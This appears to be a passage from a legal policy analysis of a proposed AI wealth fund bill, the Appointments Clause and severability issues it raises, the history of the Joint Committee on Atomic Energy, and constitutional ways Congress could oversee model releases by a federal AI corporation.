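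Under that test, the new Commission is not a department, and the Secretary of the Treasury would have to appoint any inferior officers. A defender could reply that the Commission is freestanding in practice because the bill gives the Secretary no power to direct or overrule the commissioners. The Court did disregard Congress's label for Amtrak. But the words "within the Department" are hard to reconcile with that reading, and Congress could have left them out.

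The question matters first for the executive director, whom the chair would appoint with the other commissioners' agreement. The tax would probably reach well beyond the leading developers, so seven part-time commissioners could hardly study every shareholder vote themselves. An executive director who decided most of those votes would very likely be an officer, but one who only prepared papers for the commissioners would be an employee, whom the chair could hire without difficulty.

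Whether the board representatives are federal officers is a closer question. Each would sit on a private company's board, with the same vote as any other director. But a federal commission would choose them, and a federal statute would set their goals and override the duties that directors normally owe under company law. If a court saw them as officers, it would also ask who supervised them. Shareholders usually need a majority to remove a director, and the Commission would have exactly half the votes, so it might have to wait until the next election to replace a representative who ignored its instructions.

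### Does half the stock make a company governmental?

*Lebron*'s conditions include a special law creating the corporation and permanent government control of its board. A developer that pays the tax would already exist under state law, so it would not meet the first condition. A new company formed because federal law forced its parent to split off its AI business would come a little closer, but that law would apply to a whole industry, and a state would still charter the company.

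The government's stake would be permanent, since the company would match every new issue of stock and Congress could not force a sale merely by spending the fund's money. It is less clear whether the government would have a majority of the board. In a *New York Times* article before the bill appeared, Sanders promised "equal representation" on each board, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026). The bill directs the Commission to fill "the largest number" of seats to which its stock entitles it.

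The Commission could elect the entire board. Suppose a company has 200 shares, 100 of them in the fund, and nine board seats. Each share carries one vote for each seat, and the nine candidates with the most votes win. The Commission gives 100 votes to each of its nine candidates. Another candidate can tie with them only if every private shareholder votes for that candidate. If the owner of even one private share doesn't vote, the Commission fills all nine seats.

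A defender could read "entitle" more narrowly, to cover only the seats that the Commission could win even if all the private shareholders voted together against it. But the bill would still give the government an outright majority of the stock if a company underpaid the tax, because it would calculate the penalty from a 60% stake instead of 50%. An accounting mistake could therefore make the government a company's majority owner.

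A company with half its stock in the fund and half its board independent would probably remain private. If the Commission elected the whole board, a court that followed Justice Kennedy's emphasis on practical control in the second Amtrak case might well treat the company as federal. The appointments of all its directors, including those elected by private shareholders, would then have to satisfy the Appointments Clause. Users might also try to sue under the First Amendment over a model's refusals, as Michael Lebron did over his billboard.

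### If a court strikes down only part of the law

The bill has no severability clause, a provision under which the rest of a law is meant to stay in force if a court strikes down one part. Section 7852 of the Internal Revenue Code is a general clause of this kind and would cover the tax and the fund, because the bill adds both to the Code. The Commission's appointment and removal rules would be outside the Code, so a court that struck them down would have to work out what Congress would have wanted for the rest of the law.

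A court would usually delete the invalid clause and leave the Commission with all its powers. A company could object that Congress would never have given half the votes in the AI industry to commissioners whom the President could dismiss at will. The lower court in *Bowsher* reasoned this way about the automatic budget cuts. But if a court accepted the objection and struck down the whole Commission, the tax might survive, leaving the Treasury with half of each company and no instructions on how to vote its shares.

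Congress could avoid both outcomes by adding a fallback. If a court invalidated the lists or the for-cause clause, the Treasury would cast the government's votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders cast theirs. If private votes split 60 to 40, the government's would too, so the private shareholders would decide the result. Unlike the airport authority's disabling clause, this would let each company's board keep operating normally.

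### Small changes that would repair the bill

| Clause | Smallest redraft | What Congress would lose |
|---|---|---|
| The President must choose from a leader's list | The President must consider at least five names for each seat but may nominate someone else | The leaders' certainty that one of their candidates will get the seat |
| The President may dismiss commissioners only for cause | Delete the restriction, and require the President to give both houses written reasons after a dismissal | Secure terms for commissioners who disagree with the President |
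| The Commission sits within the Treasury and its chair hires the staff | Make it a freestanding body whose commissioners jointly appoint the executive director and board representatives | The chair's control over senior staff |
| The Commission fills the largest possible number of board seats | Limit it to fewer than half the seats on any board, and give penalty shares no vote | The chance to control a company's board |
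| Nothing covers partial invalidity | Add the fallback on proportional voting | The public's say in company decisions while the fallback applies |

The change to the for-cause clause would be Congress's largest concession, because it would openly give the President a power that the bill tries to deny him. Congress could regain some control by replacing the five broad goals with specific instructions. For example, the law might require the Commission to vote against any director who had approved the release of a model without outside testing. A President could still dismiss a commissioner who followed that instruction, but he could not lawfully order her replacement to ignore it.

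The board representatives need one more safeguard, such as a letter of resignation that each signs on taking the seat and that the Commission can use if it loses confidence in her. That would make the Commission's supervision effective without giving it a majority of the stock.

The bill also contains a plain drafting error. It bars commissioners from serving on company boards, then requires an annual report on what commissioners have done on those boards. Congress could easily fix this by replacing "commissioner" with "representative" in the reporting requirement.

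### Supporters, critics and prospects

Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should own part of the result and have a vote on how the companies behave. The progressive group MoveOn started a petition for the bill, *Tell Congress*, which stresses the payments to households. Some of the companies have themselves proposed public wealth funds, and the bill's findings quote OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither quotation mentions a compulsory transfer of half a company's stock, however, so supporting such a fund does not imply accepting this bill.

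Startup investors reacted angrily. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, called the bill "a war on building startups in America" (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill*). The libertarian magazine *Reason* warned that such a fund's money could tempt officials into fraud.

The American Action Forum made a more specific objection to the board seats. Federal antitrust law bars one person from being a director of two competing companies, because that person could coordinate them. The Commission would have representatives at all the main rivals, and every representative would have to pursue the same five goals. The bill forbids the Commission to vote its stock in a way that coordinates competitors, but the Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when the representatives share the same instructions. That doubt seems justified. If all the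 representatives voted to delay new models for more safety tests, they would promote public safety and reduce competition at the same time.

Fortune (2026) reported that the bill had no official cosponsors when Sanders introduced it. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) noted that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law's constitutionality if it passed.

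Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so Sanders would have to reintroduce this one in January 2027. *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026) reports that he plans several AI bills for the new year and also wants to ban the development of superintelligent AI. President Trump could veto any of them. Even if every Democrat voted to override, their 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats would leave them 31 representatives and 11 senators short. Trump would have another reason to veto this bill, since Schumer and Jeffries would write the lists.

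### Other proposals for federal ownership

By December 2026, the executive branch had gone further with public ownership than Congress had, though mostly outside AI development. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, whose analyst Tad DeHaven said the administration had acted without congressional approval. The headline is somewhat overstated, since the Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* reported that 15 of the 41 deals had closed, four had closed in part, and 22 had only been announced.

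The terms of these deals vary, and the largest gives the government little say in management. The Intel stake came without a board seat, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* noted. Under a wider version of Sam Altman's idea for a 5% government stake in OpenAI, other leading developers would give the same share to a government-run fund, according to Mint. Trump has also talked about a government stake in Nvidia, but IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) reported no decision on its size or voting rights.

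Congress learns little about what the government is doing with its shares when the stakes are small and come without board seats. The 2008 bank rescue fund had a special inspector general, a congressional oversight panel and regular audits by the Government Accountability Office. Fortune (2026) found no comparable oversight of the government's current holdings.

A Senate defence bill would fill a little of that gap. Section 1053 would require the Pentagon to send congressional committees the full terms of its past investments within 30 days. Section 1051 would authorize the Pentagon to buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, chemicals and batteries until 2037. Neither section targets AI developers, but Congress could easily copy the reporting rule for investments in them. The rule gives committees information without letting them approve or cancel a deal, so it avoids the problem in *Chadha*.

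Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington has proposed a different kind of control. Under her National AI Charter Act, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and all charters would come up for renewal every ten years. Boards would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a framework that she had not yet introduced as a bill.

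Jayapal's plan would regulate companies without buying them, but its rules for approving charters need careful drafting. Congress may grant a charter by passing a law that goes to the President. If Congress let a committee, or the two houses without the President, refuse to renew a charter, that would be a legislative veto. The board seats would be safe if unions and the companies filled them. If congressional leaders filled them, the plan could face the objection raised in the airport case, that agents of Congress were supervising a business.

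Some commentators want to go further than any bill. Spencer Ackerman, a journalist, argues for outright nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). *Why we need a TVA for AI*, by Kim Sung-jae, a professor of business administration, takes as its model the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that Congress founded during the Depression. Kim also mentions proposals for golden shares, which would let a government veto company decisions that threaten public safety.

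A golden share could give the government a say over dangerous releases without making it the owner of half the company. Congress could let the Secretary of Commerce hold the share and specify in the law when to use it, for instance if a model failed a required test. Congress could not give the share to the Speaker or a committee, because the holder would be managing public property and blocking company decisions without Congress passing a new law.

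## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy: controls Congress can keep

Congress has closely controlled a federal technology monopoly before, without choosing or dismissing the people who ran it. From 1946 to 1977, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons and nuclear material. The President appointed the AEC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent. The committee influenced them through its rights to information, waiting periods and power over their budget. Most of those methods are still lawful.

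### A committee to watch five commissioners

The first serious bill on atomic energy, which the War Department drafted in 1945, would have sharply limited the President's power to remove the new agency's leaders. President Truman privately withdrew his support, partly for that reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. The bill that passed in 1946, written by Senator Brien McMahon, let the President remove the commissioners and created a joint committee of Congress to oversee them. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said many members disliked giving five commissioners "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but feared that refusing would endanger national security.

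The committee had nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from either house could belong to the same party. The Speaker and the President pro tempore appointed the members, who could keep all their other committee seats, so senior legislators were willing to join. The committee had about 20 staff at a time when most committees could hire ten.

Every bill on atomic energy went to the Joint Committee, which could send the same bill to both houses. When the House and Senate passed different versions, its members usually negotiated the compromise.

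### What the AEC had to tell the committee

The 1946 law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and told every other agency to supply information on request. The committee heard about many proposals before they were final, so it could argue for changes.

Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

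The committee's right to information did not always give it a say in decisions. The memorandum *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records a meeting that May about resuming the transfer of nuclear weapons to allied forces, which President Kennedy had already decided to do.

A commissioner could also refuse to cooperate. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman from 1953, withheld some information from the committee because he also advised President Eisenhower in confidence. He clashed bitterly with the committee and declined another term in 1958. The committee's senators supported his successor, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency. McCone later sided with the committee even against the President's budget.

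### Waiting periods and yearly authorizations

From 1951, before the AEC could share any secret atomic data with another country, it had to submit its plan to the committee and wait thirty days while Congress was in session. Congress later added waiting periods for other decisions, including long-term electricity contracts and changes to the secrecy rules for nuclear materials.

A rule that counts only days in session can cause trouble near the end of the year. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961), a September hearing record, includes a State Department letter asking Congress to act on the agreement before adjourning.

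The committee's control over spending grew more slowly. Congress usually passes an authorization to approve a program and then an appropriation to fund it. The AEC began with a permanent authorization, so the committee had no regular bill it could use to direct the agency. In 1954 Congress began to require authorization for new construction and land purchases, and by 1963 the requirement covered everything the AEC did. The committee used these bills to start projects that the executive branch opposed.

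### Locks on nuclear weapons in Europe

In late 1960 a group from the committee inspected NATO bases. American law required the United States to keep custody of its nuclear weapons there. Chet Holifield, who soon became the committee's chairman, thought this custody was a fiction at some bases because allied forces had practical control. He worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which rebels would seize the weapons.

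Harold Agnew, a scientist advising the committee, suggested an electronic lock with a master control in American hands. An AEC commissioner was on the trip, and the agency's laboratories soon began developing the device. Holifield sent the group's report to Kennedy in a letter (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961). In June 1962, Kennedy approved the locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces (White House, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, 1962).

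That was more than the committee wanted. Holifield discussed the locks with General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a secret session in September (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962, transcript). Holifield feared that locks on weapons under sole American control might delay their use in a war. The committee had written to the President about this and was about to question officials on a $23.3 million request to pay for the locks.

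Holifield was describing his own committee's work, so he may have exaggerated its part. But Lemnitzer told him that the committee's recommendations on NATO had been very helpful, and the order of events fits his account. The committee had no power to change how the military guarded its weapons. It inspected the bases, proposed a remedy and persuaded people who did, but it could not then stop them from going further.

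### Why Congress abolished the committee

The committee's closeness to the AEC became its main weakness. Representative Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that nobody clearly understood which policies the committee decided and which the AEC decided. Symington was shocked by how much influence the committee gave Admiral Hyman Rickover, who promoted nuclear submarines. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

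The joint committee's control of secret information also left other legislators unable to challenge it. In 1974, both houses passed a bill to give nuclear information to other committees and members, and to make the joint committee's members report to their own houses every year. The Atomic Energy Commission told the White House it had no objection.

By then, many people thought the AEC should not both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1974, Congress replaced it with two agencies, one for regulation and one for research and development. Other committees took over parts of the joint committee's work, and some of its members lost their enthusiasm for nuclear power. The U.S. Congress (1977) passed a law abolishing the joint committee that summer, and the law received final approval on September 20. Under *42 USC 2258*, any law that mentions the joint committee now refers to the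 ordinary House and Senate committees responsible for the subject.

A joint committee on AI could develop the same problem. If all its members wanted the United States to have the best models, they might press the example corporation to release one early instead of asking about failed tests. Congress can reduce that risk by giving the same right to information to at least two committees with different interests, such as technology and national security, and by limiting how long members serve.

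Copying the 1946 law would not necessarily recreate the joint committee's power. The Congressional Research Service attributes much of that power to the committee's members and circumstances. Few other legislators understood nuclear technology or cared much about it, whereas many legislators already have opinions about AI. The committee also never operated while different parties controlled the House and Senate.

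### Which of its powers would survive *Chadha*

| The committee's power | Lawful today? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To receive full and current information | Yes | The House and Senate intelligence committees have had the same right since the 1970s. |
| To question nominees | Yes | The full Senate still decides whether to consent. |
| To write yearly authorization bills | Yes | Both houses pass them and the President can veto them. |
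| To make the AEC wait thirty days | Yes, if only a new law can stop the decision | Congress may delay all decisions of one kind equally. |
| To block a decision without a new law | No | This is a legislative veto. |
| To approve changes in the AEC's staff structure | Only as an informal custom | A legal right to approve them would be a committee veto. |

The Congressional Research Service calls the thirty-day periods legislative vetoes because they were meant to let the committee block a decision. Congress can still require a waiting period, but it can no longer let a committee cancel the decision when the period ends. It also cannot let the committee shorten the wait for proposals it likes, because that would create pressure similar to what the airport directors faced in *Hechinger*.

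The staffing custom depended on the AEC's cooperation. Dixie Lee Ray, the AEC's chairman in 1973, reorganized her staff without the committee's approval, and the change stood.

The AEC commissioners' protection from removal would probably also fail, for a different reason. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* gave them the same for-cause protection that the Supreme Court struck down in *Slaughter*, and the AEC licensed private companies.

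### Senate consent and its refusal

Congress can stagger the directors' terms at the example corporation so that one ends each year. Senators could then regularly question nominees about the corporation's recent releases and ask for commitments about the next ones. They can block a nominee by voting no or by never holding a vote. A President who expects opposition may choose someone they will accept.

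An empty seat also puts some pressure on the President, because the federal law on temporary replacements does not cover the boards of government corporations. The President might still fill the seat for a limited time if the Senate took a long enough recess. If the statute lets a director stay until a successor arrives, the Senate's refusal to confirm one will keep the old director in office.

The power to confirm directors gives senators much less control after the vote than before it. McCone kept his promises to the joint committee, but a President can now dismiss a director for keeping similar ones. The Senate can respond by refusing to confirm a replacement, though this achieves little if the remaining directors can run the enterprise without one.

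### Quorum and voting rules

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must be present for a board to act. Suppose the example corporation's statute sets the quorum at four and lets a majority of those present decide. If the President dismisses three directors who oppose a release, the other four can still meet, and three of them can approve it.

If the statute instead requires five votes for a release, however many directors are in office, those four cannot approve one. The President needs the Senate to confirm at least one more director. With the usual split of four directors from the President's party and three from the other, at least one opposition director must also agree.

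The Congressional Research Service suggests both quorum and supermajority rules as responses to *Slaughter*. It notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. A court might object to a rule so strict that the board could hardly ever act, but a five-vote requirement is much less strict.

These rules have two weaknesses. The President may nominate someone from the other party who shares his views on AI, and the Senate may confirm her. The rules can also prevent useful decisions. If every decision required five votes, three directors could stop the corporation from withdrawing a dangerous model. Congress should therefore require five votes to release a model but let any three directors suspend one. It should also let the chief executive suspend a model when the board lacks a quorum.

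### Duties written into the statute

Congress can also limit what the managers may lawfully do. The statute might forbid the corporation from releasing a model until independent testers have checked whether it helps users break into computer systems and the corporation has published a summary of the results. If a director who insisted on the tests were dismissed, her successor would still be bound by the requirement.

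Enforcement depends on someone having standing to sue. Congress can help by giving outside testers a contract that entitles them to the model before release, so they have a specific right to defend in court.

A detailed test may also go out of date before Congress can replace it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in July that the group had begun following nine more benchmarks in one month and then another thirteen. A statute that named one benchmark could soon require a test that every new model passed. A better statute would name the danger and require the board to choose a suitable test by published rule. This would return some discretion to the directors, but they would have to defend their choice in public.

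### Yearly funding and expiry dates

The example corporation would need large sums for computing, so yearly authorization and appropriation would give Congress its most regular control. An authorization could approve one new training run and no more. An appropriation could bar the use of money to release a model that failed a required test. Both would be laws, so neither would raise the problem in *Chadha*. But a clause that let a committee approve transfers of money between projects would raise it, because the clause would be a legislative veto.

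Committees can also write instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. These reports are not law, but an agency that ignores them may get less money the next year. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a committee could use such instructions to regain some of the influence it once had through the legislative veto.

Congress's control over funding weakens if the corporation can cover its costs from sales. Congress should require it to pay its receipts into the Treasury and ask for a new appropriation every year. Even then, Congress may hesitate to use its power, because a general funding cut would stop safety testing as well as training. Congress could fund testing for two years and new training runs for one, which would make a threat to withhold training money more believable.

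An expiry date partly addresses Justice Gorsuch's concern that Congress cannot easily take back powers it has given away. If the board's authority to release models ends after three years, its supporters must pass a renewal to extend it, and either house can block the renewal by doing nothing.

Congress might renew the authority without examining how the board had used it, or let it lapse by accident during an unrelated dispute. The expiry date should therefore apply only to the authority to release new models, so that after a lapse the directors could still repair, restrict and withdraw models already in use.

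### Audits, subpoenas and secret briefings

Congress included an audit by the Comptroller General in the 1954 law. A modern statute could give the Government Accountability Office access to the example corporation's spending, test records and security logs, and to the models themselves. Its auditors could compare what the corporation told Congress with what its engineers recorded. They could publish their findings, but they could not order the directors to act on them, because *Bowsher* bars the Comptroller General from executing the law. An audit may also take months and require specialists whom AI companies pay far more than the government does.

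Committees can subpoena testimony and documents. Subpoenas are most useful for settled facts, such as who knew about a failed test. They work less well for the President's private discussions, because he can claim confidentiality and the board may release the model before a court rules. Congress can avoid some of these disputes by requiring the corporation to send it test results automatically, before anyone has a reason to hide them.

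Some results will have to remain secret because outsiders could learn from them how to misuse a model. The directors can describe these results to a committee in a classified briefing, but the members then cannot explain the danger to voters or to most of their colleagues. The intelligence committees have the same right to be "fully and currently informed" that the atomic energy committee had, yet the 9/11 Commission called oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" in 2004. For the example corporation, Congress could require a public summary of each secret briefing that states whether the model passed.

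### Advisory commissions

Under *Buckley*, Congress may still appoint advisers. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Senior members of congressional committees chose twelve of its fifteen members, and the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce chose the other three. The commission published its final recommendations in 2021.

A similar commission could review the example corporation's test methods each year. The statute could require the board to answer each recommendation in writing within sixty days, which would make good advice harder to ignore. The board could still reject the advice, and a commission that reports once a year will miss many releases. The commission's members may also have financial interests in AI companies, so Congress should require them to disclose their investments.

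### A report-and-wait rule for model releases

A report-and-wait rule is the nearest lawful substitute for a congressional veto. Suppose Congress applies one to every new model that the example corporation offers to outside users. Minor repairs to an existing model are exempt. The rule works as follows:

1. The board approves the release and sends both houses its reasons, the test results and the proposed safety rules. Secret details go to the committees that handle classified information.
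2. The release waits for thirty calendar days. No committee can shorten or lengthen that time.
3. Any member may introduce a joint resolution against the release. If a committee has not acted within seven days, a supporter can force a vote by the full house. The statute limits debate, so a minority of senators cannot delay the vote.
4. Suppose both houses pass the resolution and send it to the President on day 14. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, so he must decide by day 26 at the latest.
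5. If he vetoes it, Congress has at least four days left to override him before the waiting period ends.
6. If the resolution has not become law by the end of day 30, the board may release the model.

Simple majorities can pass the resolution. Overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance, so either 146 representatives or 34 senators can sustain the veto and let the release proceed. Since the President can dismiss the directors, he will usually support a release they have approved. In most disputes, then, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses, so it would rarely block a release this way.

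The wait would still be useful. Outside experts could examine the test results, and a committee could question the chief executive while she could still change her plans. If they found a serious error, the President might rather have the board postpone the release than defend it. The joint committee used similar means to influence the security of weapons in Europe.

Four days is a short time for two override votes, but a fixed waiting period is safer than one that extends automatically after a veto. The Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law on agency regulations, has a similar extension for major rules. Such an extension gives legal effect to a resolution that the President has rejected, and someone whose access to the model was delayed could challenge it under *Chadha*.

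The rule also leaves a gap, because it covers only releases to outside users. The corporation could run a new model on its own computers, or give it to another federal agency, without waiting. Congress would need to separately require the corporation to report such uses.

### Sixty legislative days and seven weeks

Congress could instead copy the sixty legislative days of the 1991 airport law, which last at least 84 calendar days.

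Epoch AI measured how long the most capable models stay ahead, ranking them on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. Seventeen models held first place between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 84 days, and only two models, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, are known to have led longer. The last of the seventeen was still in first place when the data ended, so its full time there is unknown.

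If the example corporation had the world's best model when its board approved a release, a rival would therefore probably overtake it before sixty legislative days had passed, and private developers would not have to wait to release theirs.

These figures probably understate the typical lead a little, because Epoch counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. A model in second place can also be very useful, since a federal agency that wants reliable software may not care whether a rival scored slightly higher. The delay would hurt more if Congress expected the corporation to compete for private customers or to keep the country ahead of foreign developers.

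Thirty calendar days would use up about three-fifths of a seven-week lead. That is still a substantial delay, but it gives Congress enough time to pass a resolution and vote on an override. The main drawback of calendar days is that the board could send its report just as Congress left for the August recess. The statute could start the thirty days only when both houses were back in session, but models finished in August would then take much longer to reach users.

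### The emergency exception

Sometimes a delay is more dangerous than a release. Suppose criminals find a way to make the corporation's existing model reveal its users' private files, and the only reliable remedy is to replace it with a new model. The statute could let the board release the replacement at once under these conditions:

- Five directors find in writing that waiting would probably cause serious harm to users or the public.
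- The board sends Congress that finding and the test results within 24 hours.
- The emergency permission ends after thirty days unless the board has also submitted the model through the ordinary procedure.

The board itself must decide whether to waive the wait, because a committee with that power would have the kind of control over the directors that the court rejected in *Hechinger*. A court could review the board's finding, as courts already do when an agency claims an emergency to avoid the pause during a bid protest.

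The directors might call every rival's new model an emergency, so the statute should say that competition alone does not count as one. It should also exclude any release that lets users download the model and run it on their own computers, because the corporation could not take those copies back if Congress later passed a law against the release.
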